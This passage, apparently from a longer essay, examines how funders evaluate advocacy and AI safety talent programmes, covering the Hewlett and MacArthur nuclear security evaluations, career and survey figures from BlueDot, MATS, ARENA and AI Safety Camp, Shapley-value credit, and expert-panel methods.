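Toma (2022), who led a network of peace and security funders, estimated that the decision would leave the field with a funding gap of about $5 million a year, even after new funders had arrived.

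The MacArthur Foundation now describes the 2020 evaluation's findings more favorably than the evaluators did. Its *Nuclear Challenges* says ORS Impact found that grantees had "a significant impact towards reducing the risk posed by nuclear weapons", then adds that there was no clear path to the larger goals. The evaluators, Gienapp and her colleagues, had reported useful progress on policy but no sign that the grants had changed the world's stock of weapons material.

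### Hewlett's decision not to count targets

The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation ran a smaller programme, the Nuclear Security Initiative, from 2008 to 2014. ORS Impact's *The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation's Nuclear Security Initiative* (2015) describes the programme and covers 128 grants worth $24.7 million. Hewlett wanted to reduce the risk of a nuclear disaster and set more than 100 targets, including treaties for the US Senate to approve and agreements for NATO to adopt.

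The evaluators, whose firm later worked for MacArthur, chose not to judge the programme by whether it had met these targets. They interviewed 35 people and analysed 720 reports by grantees and programme officers. They asked where Hewlett's money had made a difference and where meaningful progress had occurred, which assumed that the money had made some difference and that there had been some progress.

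They compared policy change to an iceberg, with a new treaty as the visible tip and stronger alliances, better communication and closer relationships with officials below the waterline. David Shorr, a consultant programme officer, welcomed this approach in a post for the Hewlett Foundation, writing that the best response to the difficulty of measuring policy work was to "broaden the notion of what is considered a success".

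#### What the broader view gained

The evaluators had good reason to distrust the existing measurements. Programme officers had marked more than 80 per cent of grants as meeting their targets, but grantees knew they might lose their funding if they admitted failure. Many of the targets were also easy for grantees to control. *Exit Strategies* (The Foundation Review, 2017), by two of the evaluators and two Hewlett staff, explains that grantees reported on such things as how many conferences they had organised and whether participants were satisfied. Nobody had systematically measured whether this work advanced the policy targets.

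The evaluators looked beyond the targets and found a result that Hewlett had not planned for. Interviewees said the foundation had persuaded researchers and campaigners to work together, and that this had helped win Senate approval in 2010 for New START, a treaty limiting US and Russian nuclear weapons. A scorecard might have recorded the treaty but not the collaboration.

The strongest single result was a target, the code of conduct that the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, one of Hewlett's main grantees, negotiated with companies that sell nuclear reactors. The evaluators considered this a rare case in which they could confirm a clear causal link between grants and a policy result. Contribution analysis suits this kind of case.

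#### What it lost

The evaluation does not give the number of policy targets, out of about 100, that Hewlett's grantees reached. This is a serious omission, because outsiders can check a treaty or a NATO agreement far more easily than a stronger relationship. The evaluators could have published the count, explained which targets had become unreasonable because of events, and still described the unexpected results.

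The interviews illustrate the risk of choosing a measure after the work is done. Grantees at first said that work on US-China relations and on agreements within NATO had stalled or failed. When the evaluators questioned them further, they described less visible gains, such as progress towards a common language for Americans and Chinese to discuss nuclear security. The evaluators concluded that grantees had overlooked real progress because it was not among their targets. They may be right, but most people can find something encouraging to say about several years of their own work if an interviewer keeps asking, so the second answer is weaker evidence than the first.

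Later evidence casts some doubt on the main finding too. In 2015, interviewees said that the habit of coordinated campaigning had outlasted the fight over New START. Five years later, Gienapp and colleagues found that nuclear organisations did not usually coordinate deliberately unless they had a particular policy to promote. Coordination may have faded after Hewlett left, as the 2015 evaluators had feared, or the interviewees may have overstated it. If Hewlett had written down in 2010 what a coordinated field would look like, the later evaluators could have checked which explanation was right.

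The evaluators said their purpose was learning, not accountability. Their findings could not have saved the programme, because Hewlett had decided to end it in 2013, more than a year before the evaluation. Its priorities had shifted and it saw fewer political opportunities.

The contrast between the two foundations matches what Onderco (2025) found in *Civil Society and Nuclear Risk Reduction*, a study based on more than 40 interviews with people in the nuclear field. When he defined success narrowly, as directly reducing the risk of nuclear weapons use, he concluded that the field had "not really" succeeded. When he included new networks, ideas and participants, he thought it had done well. Funders he interviewed were frustrated that they could not shift policy but satisfied that they had brought in new voices. A funder who chooses between these definitions after seeing the results can reach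 either verdict.

### When good advocates change course

Many advocates object that milestones reward people for following a plan, when the best campaigners drop a plan that has stopped working. Hewlett's experience supports this objection. An expert who reviewed the initiative partway through thought its early successes, New START and the code of conduct, made further targets likely to be met. Then the Fukushima accident hurt the prospects for nuclear energy, Russia annexed Crimea, and Congress became more gridlocked. Some interviewees said Hewlett kept its target for a treaty banning nuclear tests after Senate approval was no longer realistic.

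A new programme officer saw that policy victories had become unlikely and concentrated on helping organisations work together. Grantees still reported progress against the old targets, so the foundation had no systematic record of whether her new approach was working. Grantees told the evaluators they valued general funding because it let them respond to events. A funder that held them strictly to three-year-old targets could have penalised the ones with the best judgment.

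However, a revised plan can have dates and failure levels, like the original. If fewer than ten government offices have asked the AI policy graduates for advice by the end of 2029, the foundation might decide to work with companies instead. It would record that the first route had failed, explain why it expected the second to do better, and set new milestones for 2031. Only results from after the revision would count as evidence for the new plan, because the foundation already knew the earlier results when it wrote the plan.

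The article in The Foundation Review recommends that funders agree at the start on triggers that will make them reconsider. A trigger for Hewlett's test-ban work might have been a White House statement that it would not seek a Senate vote. Agreeing on triggers gives a grantee permission to change course before the grant ends and stops the funder from waiting indefinitely for conditions to improve.

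MacArthur only partly revised its plan after Donald Trump's election. In 2017, its board agreed to put more money into protecting the nuclear regime. The date and reason for this change were clear, but the foundation did not significantly change its methods or the results it expected. It also did not say how far the regime could deteriorate before the foundation would need a different approach, and evaluators were still asking it to decide this three years later.

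A funder can use revision to avoid harder tests if the new milestones are always easier. In another policy programme, Hewlett replaced questions about progress towards policy goals with questions about grantees' access to policymakers, and its Cyber Initiative began by evaluating whether experts were forming a network. These are sensible questions early in a programme, but a funder that keeps returning to the first step of its plan will never learn whether that step leads to the second. If the funder keeps every version of the plan, anyone can see whether it has repeatedly met the early milestones and then replaced the plan before the harder ones came due.

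## Career counts and audience figures from AI safety programmes

AI safety programmes mostly publish results from the early steps of their theories of change, such as how many graduates work in the field or how many minutes of video people watched. These figures are useful, but a funder also needs to know how many of those graduates would have entered the field anyway.

Four training programmes have published enough detail to compare. BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact* follows up an online course on alignment, the part of AI safety concerned with making AI systems do what people intend. MATS, the research mentorship programme, surveyed its alumni in 2024. ARENA, which teaches technical skills in London, reported on a five-week course that ended in June 2026. AI Safety Camp, which puts newcomers into small research teams, paid Arb Research for an outside evaluation, published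 as *Impact assessment of AI Safety Camp*.

| Programme | People covered | Outcome counted | Result | Credited to the programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Impact, 2022 course | 342 people offered a place; no response rate for the survey | Roughly full-time work on AI safety | 123 | 20 |
| MATS, first four cohorts | 72 alumni (46% response) | Work on alignment, employed or independent | 78% | No figure for careers |
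| ARENA, May–June 2026 | All 26 who finished | Confirmed full-time job in AI safety | 6 | None |
| Arb Research on camps 4 to 6 | 101 participants, from publication records | First publication on AI or AI safety | 21 | 8 |
| Arb Research, survey of camp alumni | 24 of 249 (10% response) | Work or side projects in AI safety | 17 | 4 |

### In the field, or in the field because of the course

BlueDot's staff judged from application forms and CVs that 18 of the 342 people in the cohort already worked on AI safety when they applied. Two years later, they searched LinkedIn, personal websites and blogs, surveyed alumni, and counted 123 working on AI safety. BlueDot gives this as 37 per cent of the cohort, but 123 out of 342 is 36 per cent.

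BlueDot divides the increase of 105 people into two groups, based on their applications. Eighty-five already wanted to work on AI safety and had tentative plans to do so, and BlueDot says the course helped them find good roles sooner. The other 20 had expressed no interest in such a career. BlueDot says that most of these 20 would not be in the field without the course, but it counts all 20 in its conclusion.

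The course cost about £440 a student, or roughly £150,000 in total. That comes to about £1,200 for each person now in the field, but £7,500 for each of the 20.

Sorting people by the plans they gave in their applications is better than relying only on their memories, because they wrote those plans down before taking the course. The result could still be too high or too low. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 and drew many people to the subject, so some of the 20 might have taken it up without the course. Some of the 85 might never have acted on their plans, and applicants had a reason to sound committed.

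ARENA is unusually open about which job outcomes resulted from its course. Six of the 26 participants had full-time AI safety jobs lined up, but all six had secured them before the course began. Another six were in hiring processes, two of them as a result of being at ARENA. Of the 29 people surveyed at the end of the previous course, in February 2026, four were in hiring processes, one as a direct result of the course. In ARENA's report on the course before that, the four people with confirmed offers included some who were continuing existing work.

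A survey on the last day of a course is too early to measure careers, so most of ARENA's evidence is about skills. Participants in the summer 2026 course rated their ability to evaluate language models at 3.7 out of 10 beforehand and 7.3 afterwards. They estimated that learning all the material alone would have taken 9.6 weeks. People who have just spent five weeks on a subject would almost certainly feel more capable, so the size of the rise is weak evidence of how much they learned. ARENA already gives applicants a coding test, and it could give participants a similar test on the course material at the start and end. The results would not depend on how capable participants felt.

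### People who do not answer

MATS's 2024 survey was answered by 72 people, or 46 per cent of alumni, which implies about 157 alumni. Of the respondents, 56 worked on alignment, which is the reported 78 per cent. The share among all alumni could be anywhere from 36 per cent, if none of the other 85 worked on alignment, to 90 per cent, if all of them did. The reported figure is plausible, but alumni whose plans had worked out were probably more willing to reply.

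MATS did not report how many alumni would have entered the field without it. When it asked alumni about their publications, 78 per cent said that these "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. Someone who thinks there was a one-in-ten chance that their publication would not have happened can honestly answer "possibly", so the combined figure could reflect a large effect or a small one. The most common type of publication was a post on the forum LessWrong.

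Later figures from MATS are higher and harder to interpret. MATS surveyed alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 responses. An analysis of the results describes the respondents as "heavily skewed toward engaged/successful alumni" and treats the findings as an upper bound. It reports that between 83 and 100 per cent of respondents in each cohort worked at an AI safety organisation, but its summary gives 50 to 80 per cent or more. In its advertisement for summer 2026, MATS said that 80 per cent of its pre-2025 graduates work directly in AI safety or security.

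The assessment of AI Safety Camp shows how much non-response can affect a result. Four of the 24 respondents, or 17 per cent, said the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research. If nobody who ignored the survey had the same experience, the share falls to four in 249, or 1.6 per cent.

Sam Holton, who led the assessment, therefore relied more on publication records. Not counting work from the camp itself, 21 of 101 participants had first published on AI or AI safety after the camp. Eight of these had no earlier research experience in AI or related fields and had plausibly changed direction. Holton estimated with 70 per cent confidence that 5 to 10 per cent of future participants would become researchers because of the camp. With annual budgets of $60,000 to $300,000 for about 100 people, his middle estimates of the cost per new researcher were $12,000 and $30,000.

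Publication records do not depend on how much people liked the camp, and Holton could have found from them that nobody had changed direction. He had expected to find that nearly everyone was already on the way into the field. But he had no comparison group of similar people who had not attended, so he could not say how many of the eight would have published anyway. He also had ties to the camp through his employer, Arb. The camp's organisers commissioned the work, both of Arb's directors were alumni, and one of them was Holton's example of a typical researcher the camp had produced.

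*Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) audits what 17 programmes publish about their results. Thomas-Walters is an evaluator with no stake in any of them. Only two programmes gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims, and none had chosen its outcome measures before a cohort began. None had published a comparison with people who did not take part, although all of them reject most applicants and keep those applicants' scores and contact details.

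### Comparing admitted applicants with near misses

Rejected applicants can help show how many participants would have entered the field without a programme. Suppose a fellowship admits 50 people and narrowly rejects another 50. Eighteen months later, 30 of the admitted group and 20 of the rejected group work in AI safety. The fellowship can truthfully report that 60 per cent of its graduates work in the field, but 40 per cent of very similar people got there without it. This suggests that about 20 of the 30 would have done so anyway, and that the fellowship added an estimated 10 people to the field.

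This estimate depends on several assumptions:

- **The two groups were alike.** If the selectors could tell who was more likely to succeed, the admitted group would have done better even without the fellowship, and 10 is too high.
- **Rejection itself had no effect.** If rejection discouraged some people from entering the field, 10 is too high as a measure of what the fellowship taught. If some of the rejected group joined another fellowship instead, the comparison shows only how much better this one was than the alternatives.
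- **The evaluator traced both groups equally well.** A programme knows more about its alumni than about people it rejected, and may miss some of the latter who found jobs.
- **The groups did not compete for the same jobs.** Suppose there were exactly 50 jobs, and without the fellowship each group would have filled 25. The fellowship then moved five jobs from one group to the other. The comparison would still give an effect of 10, but the field would not have grown at all.

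Chance also has a large effect on the estimate when groups are this small. The usual 95 per cent interval runs from about zero to 20 people. Halving its width would take about four times as many applicants, so Thomas-Walters recommends pooling data from several programmes.

She proposes a refinement called a regression discontinuity design, in which the evaluator plots later careers against application scores and looks for a jump at the cutoff. Small differences in score near the cutoff are probably mostly noise. As evidence, she cites a senior researcher's ratings of 60 junior AI safety researchers, in which the two who later did best had started out as "somewhat above average" and "below average". This supports the assumption that applicants who just missed the cutoff resemble those who just got in, though the ratings are one person's retrospective judgment.

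A worker at ML4Good, which runs AI safety bootcamps, objected that a near-miss comparison studies the wrong people. In his experience, the best three of 15 participants often have more impact than the other 12 combined, and no narrowly rejected applicant resembles them. When another reader raised a similar point, Thomas-Walters replied that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to enter the field anyway. Both may be right. If a top participant's career is worth ten ordinary ones and the bootcamp raises her chance of entering the field by 5 percentage points, the gain is half an ordinary career, compared with a fifth of one from raising a marginal participant's chance by 20 points. A near-miss comparison would help a programme decide whether to add places, but it could miss most of the programme's total value.

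Some readers of the audit wanted a randomised trial instead. Ryan Kidd, who directs MATS, answered that its mentors are unpaid volunteers who choose their own fellows and would not accept a lottery. He also thought that every cohort mattered because powerful AI could be only a few years away. These are serious objections to a trial, but not to looking up what past applicants went on to do, which would not affect current fellows or mentors. MATS had about 2,200 applicants for about 120 places in summer 2026, and its waiting list would be a natural comparison group.

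Only employers can say whether someone equally good would have filled the job. Thomas-Walters suggests asking hiring managers, when they hire someone, what they would have done if that person had not applied. She found only one organisation that comes close to doing this, 80,000 Hours, which reports 15 placements where the employer was not otherwise considering the candidate.

### One career, three claims

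Programmes can also overstate their combined effect even when each reports its own effect accurately. Suppose a university group persuades a student to take a course, the course helps her win a fellowship, and the fellowship leads to a career in AI safety. If she would not have had this career had any of the three been missing, each programme can truthfully claim one career, and adding their claims together counts her three times.

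Several programmes can count the same person's career as a success. Adam Kaufman, a researcher at Redwood Research, says in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* that the community around Harvard's AI safety group was probably necessary for him to consider the field seriously. He also thinks a conversation at a retreat probably got him his current job, and that an internship at Redwood, which he did through MATS, was necessary too. A reader of Arb's assessment described going through AI Safety Camp, BlueDot's course and then MATS, all of which could count him. The camp's organisers list two founders of Apollo Research among their successes, although Marius Hobbhahn credits MATS for Apollo's existence.

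Each programme here claims counterfactual credit, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Divided credit instead splits a single total among the programmes. The best-known method is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. Evaluators calculate it by listing every order in which the three programmes could have become involved. In each order, they credit the programme whose arrival makes the career possible, then they average over all the orders. If the career needed all three, the last to arrive always gets the credit. Each programme is last in two of the six orders, so each receives a third.

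The table compares the two kinds of credit for one career under different assumptions about what that career required. Each cell gives the credit for the student group, the course and the fellowship, in that order.

| What the career required | Counterfactual credit | Total | Shapley value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three programmes | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1 |
| Any one of the three | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1 |
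| The group, plus either the course or the fellowship | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 1 |

If several programmes helped someone into an AI safety career and any one of them would have been enough, none of them gets counterfactual credit, even though the person would not have entered the career without at least one. Adding up the counterfactual credit for each programme can therefore understate their combined effect as well as overstate it.

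Suppose all three were necessary and each spent $10,000 on this student. Each would report one new researcher for $10,000, and a funder who added up the reports would count three researchers for $30,000 when there was only one. If the funder could have recruited a researcher some other way for $20,000, each grant would look like a bargain even though the three together were a poor use of money.

Counterfactual credit is still the right measure for a single decision. If the group and the course will continue whatever the funder does, ending the fellowship loses the whole career, so the Shapley value would mislead the funder by crediting the fellowship with only a third. The Shapley value also gives each programme a third when any one of them would have been enough, although the funder could then close two without losing anyone. For a decision about the whole set of grants, the simplest approach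 is to count each person once and compare the total with the total cost.

Shapley values also require an estimate of what would have happened under every combination of programmes, and nobody can observe most of these combinations. The shares also depend on which influences are counted. If a book and a friend were also necessary, each programme's share falls from a third to a fifth. Holton treats MATS as a next step after AI Safety Camp for many participants, and accepts that this prevents a clean comparison of the two programmes' costs per researcher.

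### Minutes watched and opinions changed

Outreach programmes reach far more people than a fellowship does but usually have much less information about them. In *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, Chen and Abramovitch tried to compare video channels by quality-adjusted viewer-minutes per dollar. They multiplied a video's views by its length and the share of it that people watched, then by scores for the importance of the audience, how well the video conveyed its message, and how far they themselves agreed with that message. Dividing by cost gave 150 to 300 adjusted minutes per dollar for good channels.

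A ten-minute video that costs $10,000 and gets 100,000 views, with viewers watching a third of it on average, would get about 33 minutes of viewing per dollar before any adjustment. An audience score of 4 raises that to 133, and a score of 12 raises it to 400. Chen and Abramovitch gave Rational Animations's audience a 4 and Robert Miles's a 12. They rated Miles's audience highly because nearly everyone they asked named him first as an AI safety communicator and a few credited him with their careers. But the people they asked already knew the field, so they would naturally think of one of its earliest and best-known creators.

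Chen and Abramovitch compare their result with YouTube advertising, which buys about eight minutes of viewing per dollar. The advertising figure is not adjusted for quality, so some of the channels' advantage may come from the quality adjustment. The underlying data were also rough. One creator replied that they had overstated his costs and greatly understated his viewing time, and that his correct score was 389, not 18. He also thought they had counted about 17 million views for a podcast that had roughly one million.

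Abramovitch, who did most of the analysis, calls these early results and does not think they should greatly change what people fund. Mox's pitch for a new programme, *A fellowship for AI safety video creators*, nevertheless describes a similar figure, about 120 viewer-minutes per dollar, as "remarkable efficiency" and proposes to pay 20 creators for three months. Viewer-minutes don't measure whether a video changed anyone's mind, and *Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos* objects that they are the wrong measure if the goal is for viewers to act.

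Surveys before and after an event come closer to measuring its effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard talk about the danger of superhuman AI. Of about 180 people present, 89 answered both times. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates and six lowered them. Among the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject before, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them.

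Soares gave the talk and co-wrote the book it was based on. The audience had chosen to come, and answered the second survey right after the talk. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people may have felt pressure to report more concern. The study had no comparison group and did not test whether the change lasted.

*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, an informal poll by AI Impacts, suggests why a comparison is important. About 500 Americans each read one of eleven arguments that AI is dangerous and estimated the danger before and after. Twenty per cent raised their estimate, 15 per cent lowered it, and the average rose by about 1.3 per cent. One of the arguments was a dummy, which said only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. It ranked third from last at raising estimates but third from the top for how compelling people found it. In an earlier, smaller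 round that listed counterarguments beneath each argument, three times as many people lowered their estimates as raised them.

People will call an argument compelling even when it gives them no reason to worry, so a survey that only asks for their reaction could produce favourable results for almost any text. This is a reason for caution about a pilot study by Wilson, in which 52 per cent of people said they were moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks after reading a three-minute article. Experts seem harder to persuade. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that AI experts became slightly more concerned after reading about AI safety, but the data were too weak to establish that the readings had an effect.

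### From a career to a lower risk

A career change reduces the risk from AI only if the person stays in the field and does good work that nobody else would have done. Companies or governments then have to act on that work, and its benefits have to outweigh any harm. Programmes have some evidence about whether people stay and how good their work is. None of the outcome reports measures the later steps.

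There is little evidence on quality. Jones (2024), in *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective*, reports that half of the participants in a BlueDot course completed a project and that 56 per cent of submitted projects were rated high-quality. If participants submitted every completed project, about 28 per cent of participants produced a high-quality one, up from about 15 per cent in the March course. These figures cover work done during the course, not what participants did later. BlueDot Impact's *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* describes two other measures, attendance and facilitators' recommendations, as probably "highly lossy proxies for impact".

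MATS has evidence on a later outcome, publication at leading conferences. In its 2025 survey, the share of respondents with such a paper ranged from 13 per cent in one recent cohort to 75 per cent in an older one, which had had more time to publish. Conferences accept papers for their scientific merit, though, not for how much they reduce the risk from AI. Arb did not assess the quality of the camp's researchers because it thought this too difficult.

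*Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* counts research years, adjusted for the quality of the research and for what would have happened anyway. Holton made a quick estimate in similar units for AI Safety Camp and got 333 adjusted years per $1 million. After a reader pointed out that the paper's model discounts future work by 20 per cent a year, Holton applied the discount, counted only the half of the recruits he assumed would become scientists, and got about 75. He added that a three-year delay before the newcomers began research would halve this figure. Such a model makes its assumptions visible, but nobody has measured most of them.

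Programmes publish even less about harm, though MATS has asked alumni about negative effects. One said the experience had made them feel out of place in the AI safety community and had slowed their involvement. Another now expected to do technical research because of MATS but was less than 70 per cent sure that this was good. Three alumni described their work as advancing AI capabilities, including two at Anthropic who worked on pretraining, the stage at which a company builds a model's general abilities. ARENA tries to select people who will work on safety, because the skills it teaches are just as useful for general AI development. Rejection may also do harm. One commenter on Arb's assessment recalled that AI Safety Camp accepted about 80 per cent of applicants in 2018, whereas MATS accepted about 3 per cent in 2023, and thought that rejection hurt uncertain applicants most.

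Programme staff have several answers to the charge that they only count growth. One, from Kidd, is that MATS mainly aims to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, not to recruit people who would otherwise never have entered the field. That is a reasonable goal, but the right measure of it is months saved, not the number of alumni in the field. In the 2024 survey, 10 per cent of alumni said MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14 per cent said one to six months. Thomas-Walters points out that a near-miss comparison could measure the time to a first job directly.

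Others argue that programmes save employers the trouble of finding and assessing candidates. Thomas-Walters accepts this and suggests asking employers what the search would otherwise have cost. One commenter thought programmes should stop worrying about whether they work and concentrate on improving, since they "certainly aren't hurting anyone", but whether they do harm is one of the things an evaluation is meant to find out. ML4Good responded by publishing an impact assessment that it had previously used only in a funding application. The assessment included a response rate and full costs, and ML4Good said it would aim to follow up rejected applicants from its next cohort.

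Kidd's deeper objection is that nobody can observe a reduction in existential risk in the near term, and that the available proxies may be badly misleading. He would welcome an independent evaluator, but thinks it would need people with rare expertise in both AI safety strategy and measurement. He says Coefficient Giving has carried out several detailed investigations of MATS's impact. It has not published them, so outsiders cannot check whether they handle the counterfactual better than the programmes' own reports do.

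## Expert panels and grantmakers' judgment

Evaluators use milestones and career counts partly to make their verdicts depend less on anyone's opinion. Teles and Schmitt, who compared the campaigns for health care reform and cap-and-trade, instead called advocacy evaluation "a form of trained judgment" in the Stanford Social Innovation Review. They thought funders should care more about finding an evaluator who knows the politics of an issue well than about the method.

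### Judging organisations and whole portfolios

Teles and Schmitt advise funders to spread their funding across many organisations and strategies, expect most to fail, and judge the return on the whole set. They consider turning down an odd strategy that would have worked as great a loss as funding one that fails. A foundation that punishes its staff for every failed grant will therefore end up with a cautious portfolio and miss the few large successes.

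A funder's results are weak evidence of skill unless the portfolio is large. Suppose 10 per cent of a good funder's grants succeed and 5 per cent of a careless funder's do. After 20 grants, the good funder has a 61 per cent chance of at least two successes and the careless one has a 26 per cent chance, so that result is only about 2.3 times as likely for the good funder. After 200 grants, their chances of at least 15 successes are 91 and 8 per cent, a ratio of about 12. Both comparisons assume that the funder can recognise a success and that grants succeed or fail independently, whereas ten grants supporting the same bill will probably fail together.

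Teles and Schmitt want funders to keep assessing reforms after they become law, because not all reforms last. US airline deregulation survived strong early opposition, while the Tax Reform Act of 1986 was gradually undone. A funder who cannot wait that long can at least ask whether the advocates have a plausible plan for defending what they won.

Their most radical suggestion is to evaluate organisations rather than particular campaigns. They would ask whether an organisation attracts talented people, notices changes in politics and reorganises when its tactics stop working. They would also count its benefits to other groups. They describe two liberal organisations that trained young writers and activists, then regularly lost them to more prominent employers. A narrow evaluation might have recorded those departures as a staffing problem.

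To learn how influential an organisation is, the evaluator asks other people in its field whom they listen to and trust. Teles and Schmitt think this is the most important kind of knowledge and the hardest to get. Rivals for the same grants may judge the organisation too harshly, friends may be too generous, and few people are candid with a consultant they have just met. They therefore want foundations to keep staff who have spent years building relationships in the field.

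Teles and Schmitt's model for the evaluator is the foreign intelligence analyst, who combines official figures, trusted informants and known liars into a picture that no single source could supply. But an analyst learns which informants to trust partly because events sometimes prove them wrong. A grantmaker in a field with few visible results gets much less correction, so long experience may make her more confident without making her more accurate. Teles and Schmitt say that conservative foundations, whose staff read their grantees' work instead of demanding metrics, have been "vindicated many times over", but they do not say how many foundations trusted their own judgment and achieved little.

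### Walton's case for written measures

Marc Holley, Matthew Carr and Mindy Hightower King of the Walton Family Foundation, a large funder of American education reform, disagreed in "Advocacy Isn't Soft", also in the Stanford Social Innovation Review. They had evaluated scores of advocacy grantees and thought the usual tools of social science suited nearly all of them.

Walton asks each grantee for a plan that connects its activities to the changes it expects. The grantee then turns the plan into measures that state who will do or change something, what will change, by when, by how much, and how anyone will know. Grantees can amend the measures through a formal process. They also write a narrative, which helps Walton interpret the results but does not directly affect the findings.

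The main example is the New Teacher Project, a charity that Walton helped to fund. Its 2009 report, *The Widget Effect*, examined why schools so rarely distinguished good teachers from poor ones. Arne Duncan, then the US education secretary, soon cited it in a speech and complained that schools treated teachers like "interchangeable widgets". For a second report, funded by a 2011 grant, Walton and the charity wrote down in advance that they expected media coverage first, then downloads from the charity's website. Duncan cited that report too.

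The word "widgets" is distinctive, so the speech is good evidence that the first report reached Duncan and gave him some of his language. It is weaker evidence that the report affected policy, because an education secretary who already wanted to change how schools assess teachers would have been glad to have a report to cite. Downloads are even weaker evidence of an effect on policy. But Walton's measures could have shown a failure. If newspapers had ignored the report, the measures would have recorded that, while a grantmaker relying on a general impression of the charity might never have noticed.

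Professional evaluators had already objected that Teles and Schmitt overlooked much of what the profession had learned. Devlin-Foltz, who directed an advocacy evaluation programme at the Aspen Institute, said evaluators could help advocates state their assumptions and later work out which were wrong. Teles and Schmitt replied that some of the new tools still relied on evaluators' judgment about what to assess, and that evaluators might as well admit it. One guide, for example, let them build a plan from any of 43 activities, interim outcomes and impacts. Teles and Schmitt also thought the tools paid too little attention to opponents, who may be organising while the advocates' own measures improve.

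In a later interview, Firetail's *A shield not a sword*, Teles said he had wanted to give people a way to "push back against nonsense", such as demands to prove in advance that a campaign would work. He named report downloads as a typical vanity metric. He compared political success to Russian roulette with 20,000 chambers, in which advocates must have the bullet ready but chance mostly decides when it fires. Yet he said he was not "a complete measurement nihilist", and wanted organisations to measure whatever helped them improve. Schmitt complained that much evaluation is "just self-justification" and advised funders to study what they do not already know.

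Trained judgment is at least as open to that complaint. A grantmaker can use the same argument that protects advocates from meaningless metrics to avoid awkward questions about her own choices. If she decides which organisations are good, and the main evidence is her opinion of them, she will probably judge them favourably whether or not they have achieved anything.

### Structured ways of asking experts

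Coffman and Reed's *Unique Methods in Advocacy Evaluation* describes two ways of using expert opinion that make this less likely. Both come from the Harvard Family Research Project, a research group that evaluates programmes for children and families.

#### Bellwether interviews

A bellwether, in this method, is an influential person, such as a legislator, business leader or newspaper editor, whose job requires following many policy issues. The evaluator chooses which kinds of people to interview, and experts nominate individuals. At least half of those chosen should have no special connection with the issue under study.

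The evaluator tells interviewees roughly what the interview will cover but not which issue it is about. The first question might ask which three issues top the state's policy agenda. The evaluator names the issue only later, then asks how familiar the person is with it, who supports and opposes it, and whether a new policy is likely within five years.

The Packard Foundation used the method to evaluate a ten-year programme to win universal preschool in California. Evaluators interviewed 40 bellwethers in 2005 and more than 70 in 2008, none of them from organisations that Packard funded. The 2008 group included 30 local leaders, so a fair comparison between the two years would have to leave them out.

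The unprompted question reduces the temptation to please the evaluator, a temptation that probably raised Open Philanthropy's ranking in its own career survey. If no bellwether mentions preschool after years of campaigning, the campaign has clearly not got it onto the agenda. If bellwethers do mention it, the campaign might not be the cause, because a governor might have taken it up for unrelated reasons. This problem would be worse for AI safety, since many bellwethers would now name AI without prompting, whatever safety advocates had done. An evaluator would need to listen for something more specific, such as a particular proposal for testing models.

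#### Policymaker ratings

In the second method, at least three to five advocates rate each policymaker. They score the policymaker's support from 1 to 4, based on what the person has said and done, and influence from 1 to 4, based on factors such as seniority and committee posts. They also rate their confidence in those two scores from 1 to 3. Repeating the ratings each year shows whether support is growing.

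The confidence score is useful because it separates knowledge from rumour. A rating based on direct contact with a senator gets a 3, while one based on an aide's polite remark that the senator "loves the issue" gets a 1. Advocates can also learn of support that never appears in a vote.

Coffman and Reed let advocates either agree on a rating together or rate separately and take the average. Separate ratings preserve more information. If three advocates rate a senator's support as 1, 2 and 4, the evaluator can see from the spread that someone may be mistaken. In a meeting, the same advocates might settle on 3 because the most senior person was sure of it.

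Neither version removes the advocates' interest in seeing progress. The support scale also gives silence and opposition the same bottom score of 1. A senator who went from ignoring the issue to fighting it would keep the same score, so the average could rise while opposition grew. Teles and Schmitt saw this weakness in many of the new tools.

#### Scoring before discussion

Panels that choose grants must also decide when reviewers should share opinions. In 2026, an online funding round let reviewers see each other's scores. A commenter on the announcement, *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai* (2026), suggested collecting reviewers' first impressions privately and comparing them with their views after discussion, to learn when discussion helps and when it only creates herding. Matt Brooks, one of the organisers, replied that they had considered hiding the scores but decided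 against it for that round.

Separate scoring helps because independent mistakes tend to cancel out. If each reviewer's score is typically wrong by 2 points, the typical error of the average is 2 × √(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*), where *n* is the number of reviewers and *r* is the correlation between their errors. With five independent reviewers, it is about 0.9 points. If the correlation is 0.5, perhaps because the reviewers read the same blogs and know the same people, it is about 1.5 points with five reviewers and still about 1.4 with 20.

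Hiding reviewers' scores from one another keeps them from copying each other's mistakes, but doesn't correct mistakes they already shared. To reduce shared mistakes, the panel needs members who would make different ones.

### How AI safety funders choose grants

The main AI safety funders all rely on judgment, but they organise it differently.

Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* for AI governance lists six criteria:

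- whether the plan could plausibly reduce catastrophic risk;
- the applicant's track record;
- the applicant's strategic judgment;
- whether the applicant has identified the main risks of the project;
- cost-effectiveness;
- scale, with first grants typically between $200,000 and $2 million a year.

The funder applied these criteria "holistically", published no weights for them, and did not plan to give feedback on most initial applications. It closed the call in January 2026, mainly so that staff could spend more time looking for gaps in the field and finding people to fill them. This approach may well produce better projects than waiting for applications, but it also makes evaluation harder, because a grantmaker who helped design a project has more reason to think well of it and no rival proposals to compare it with.

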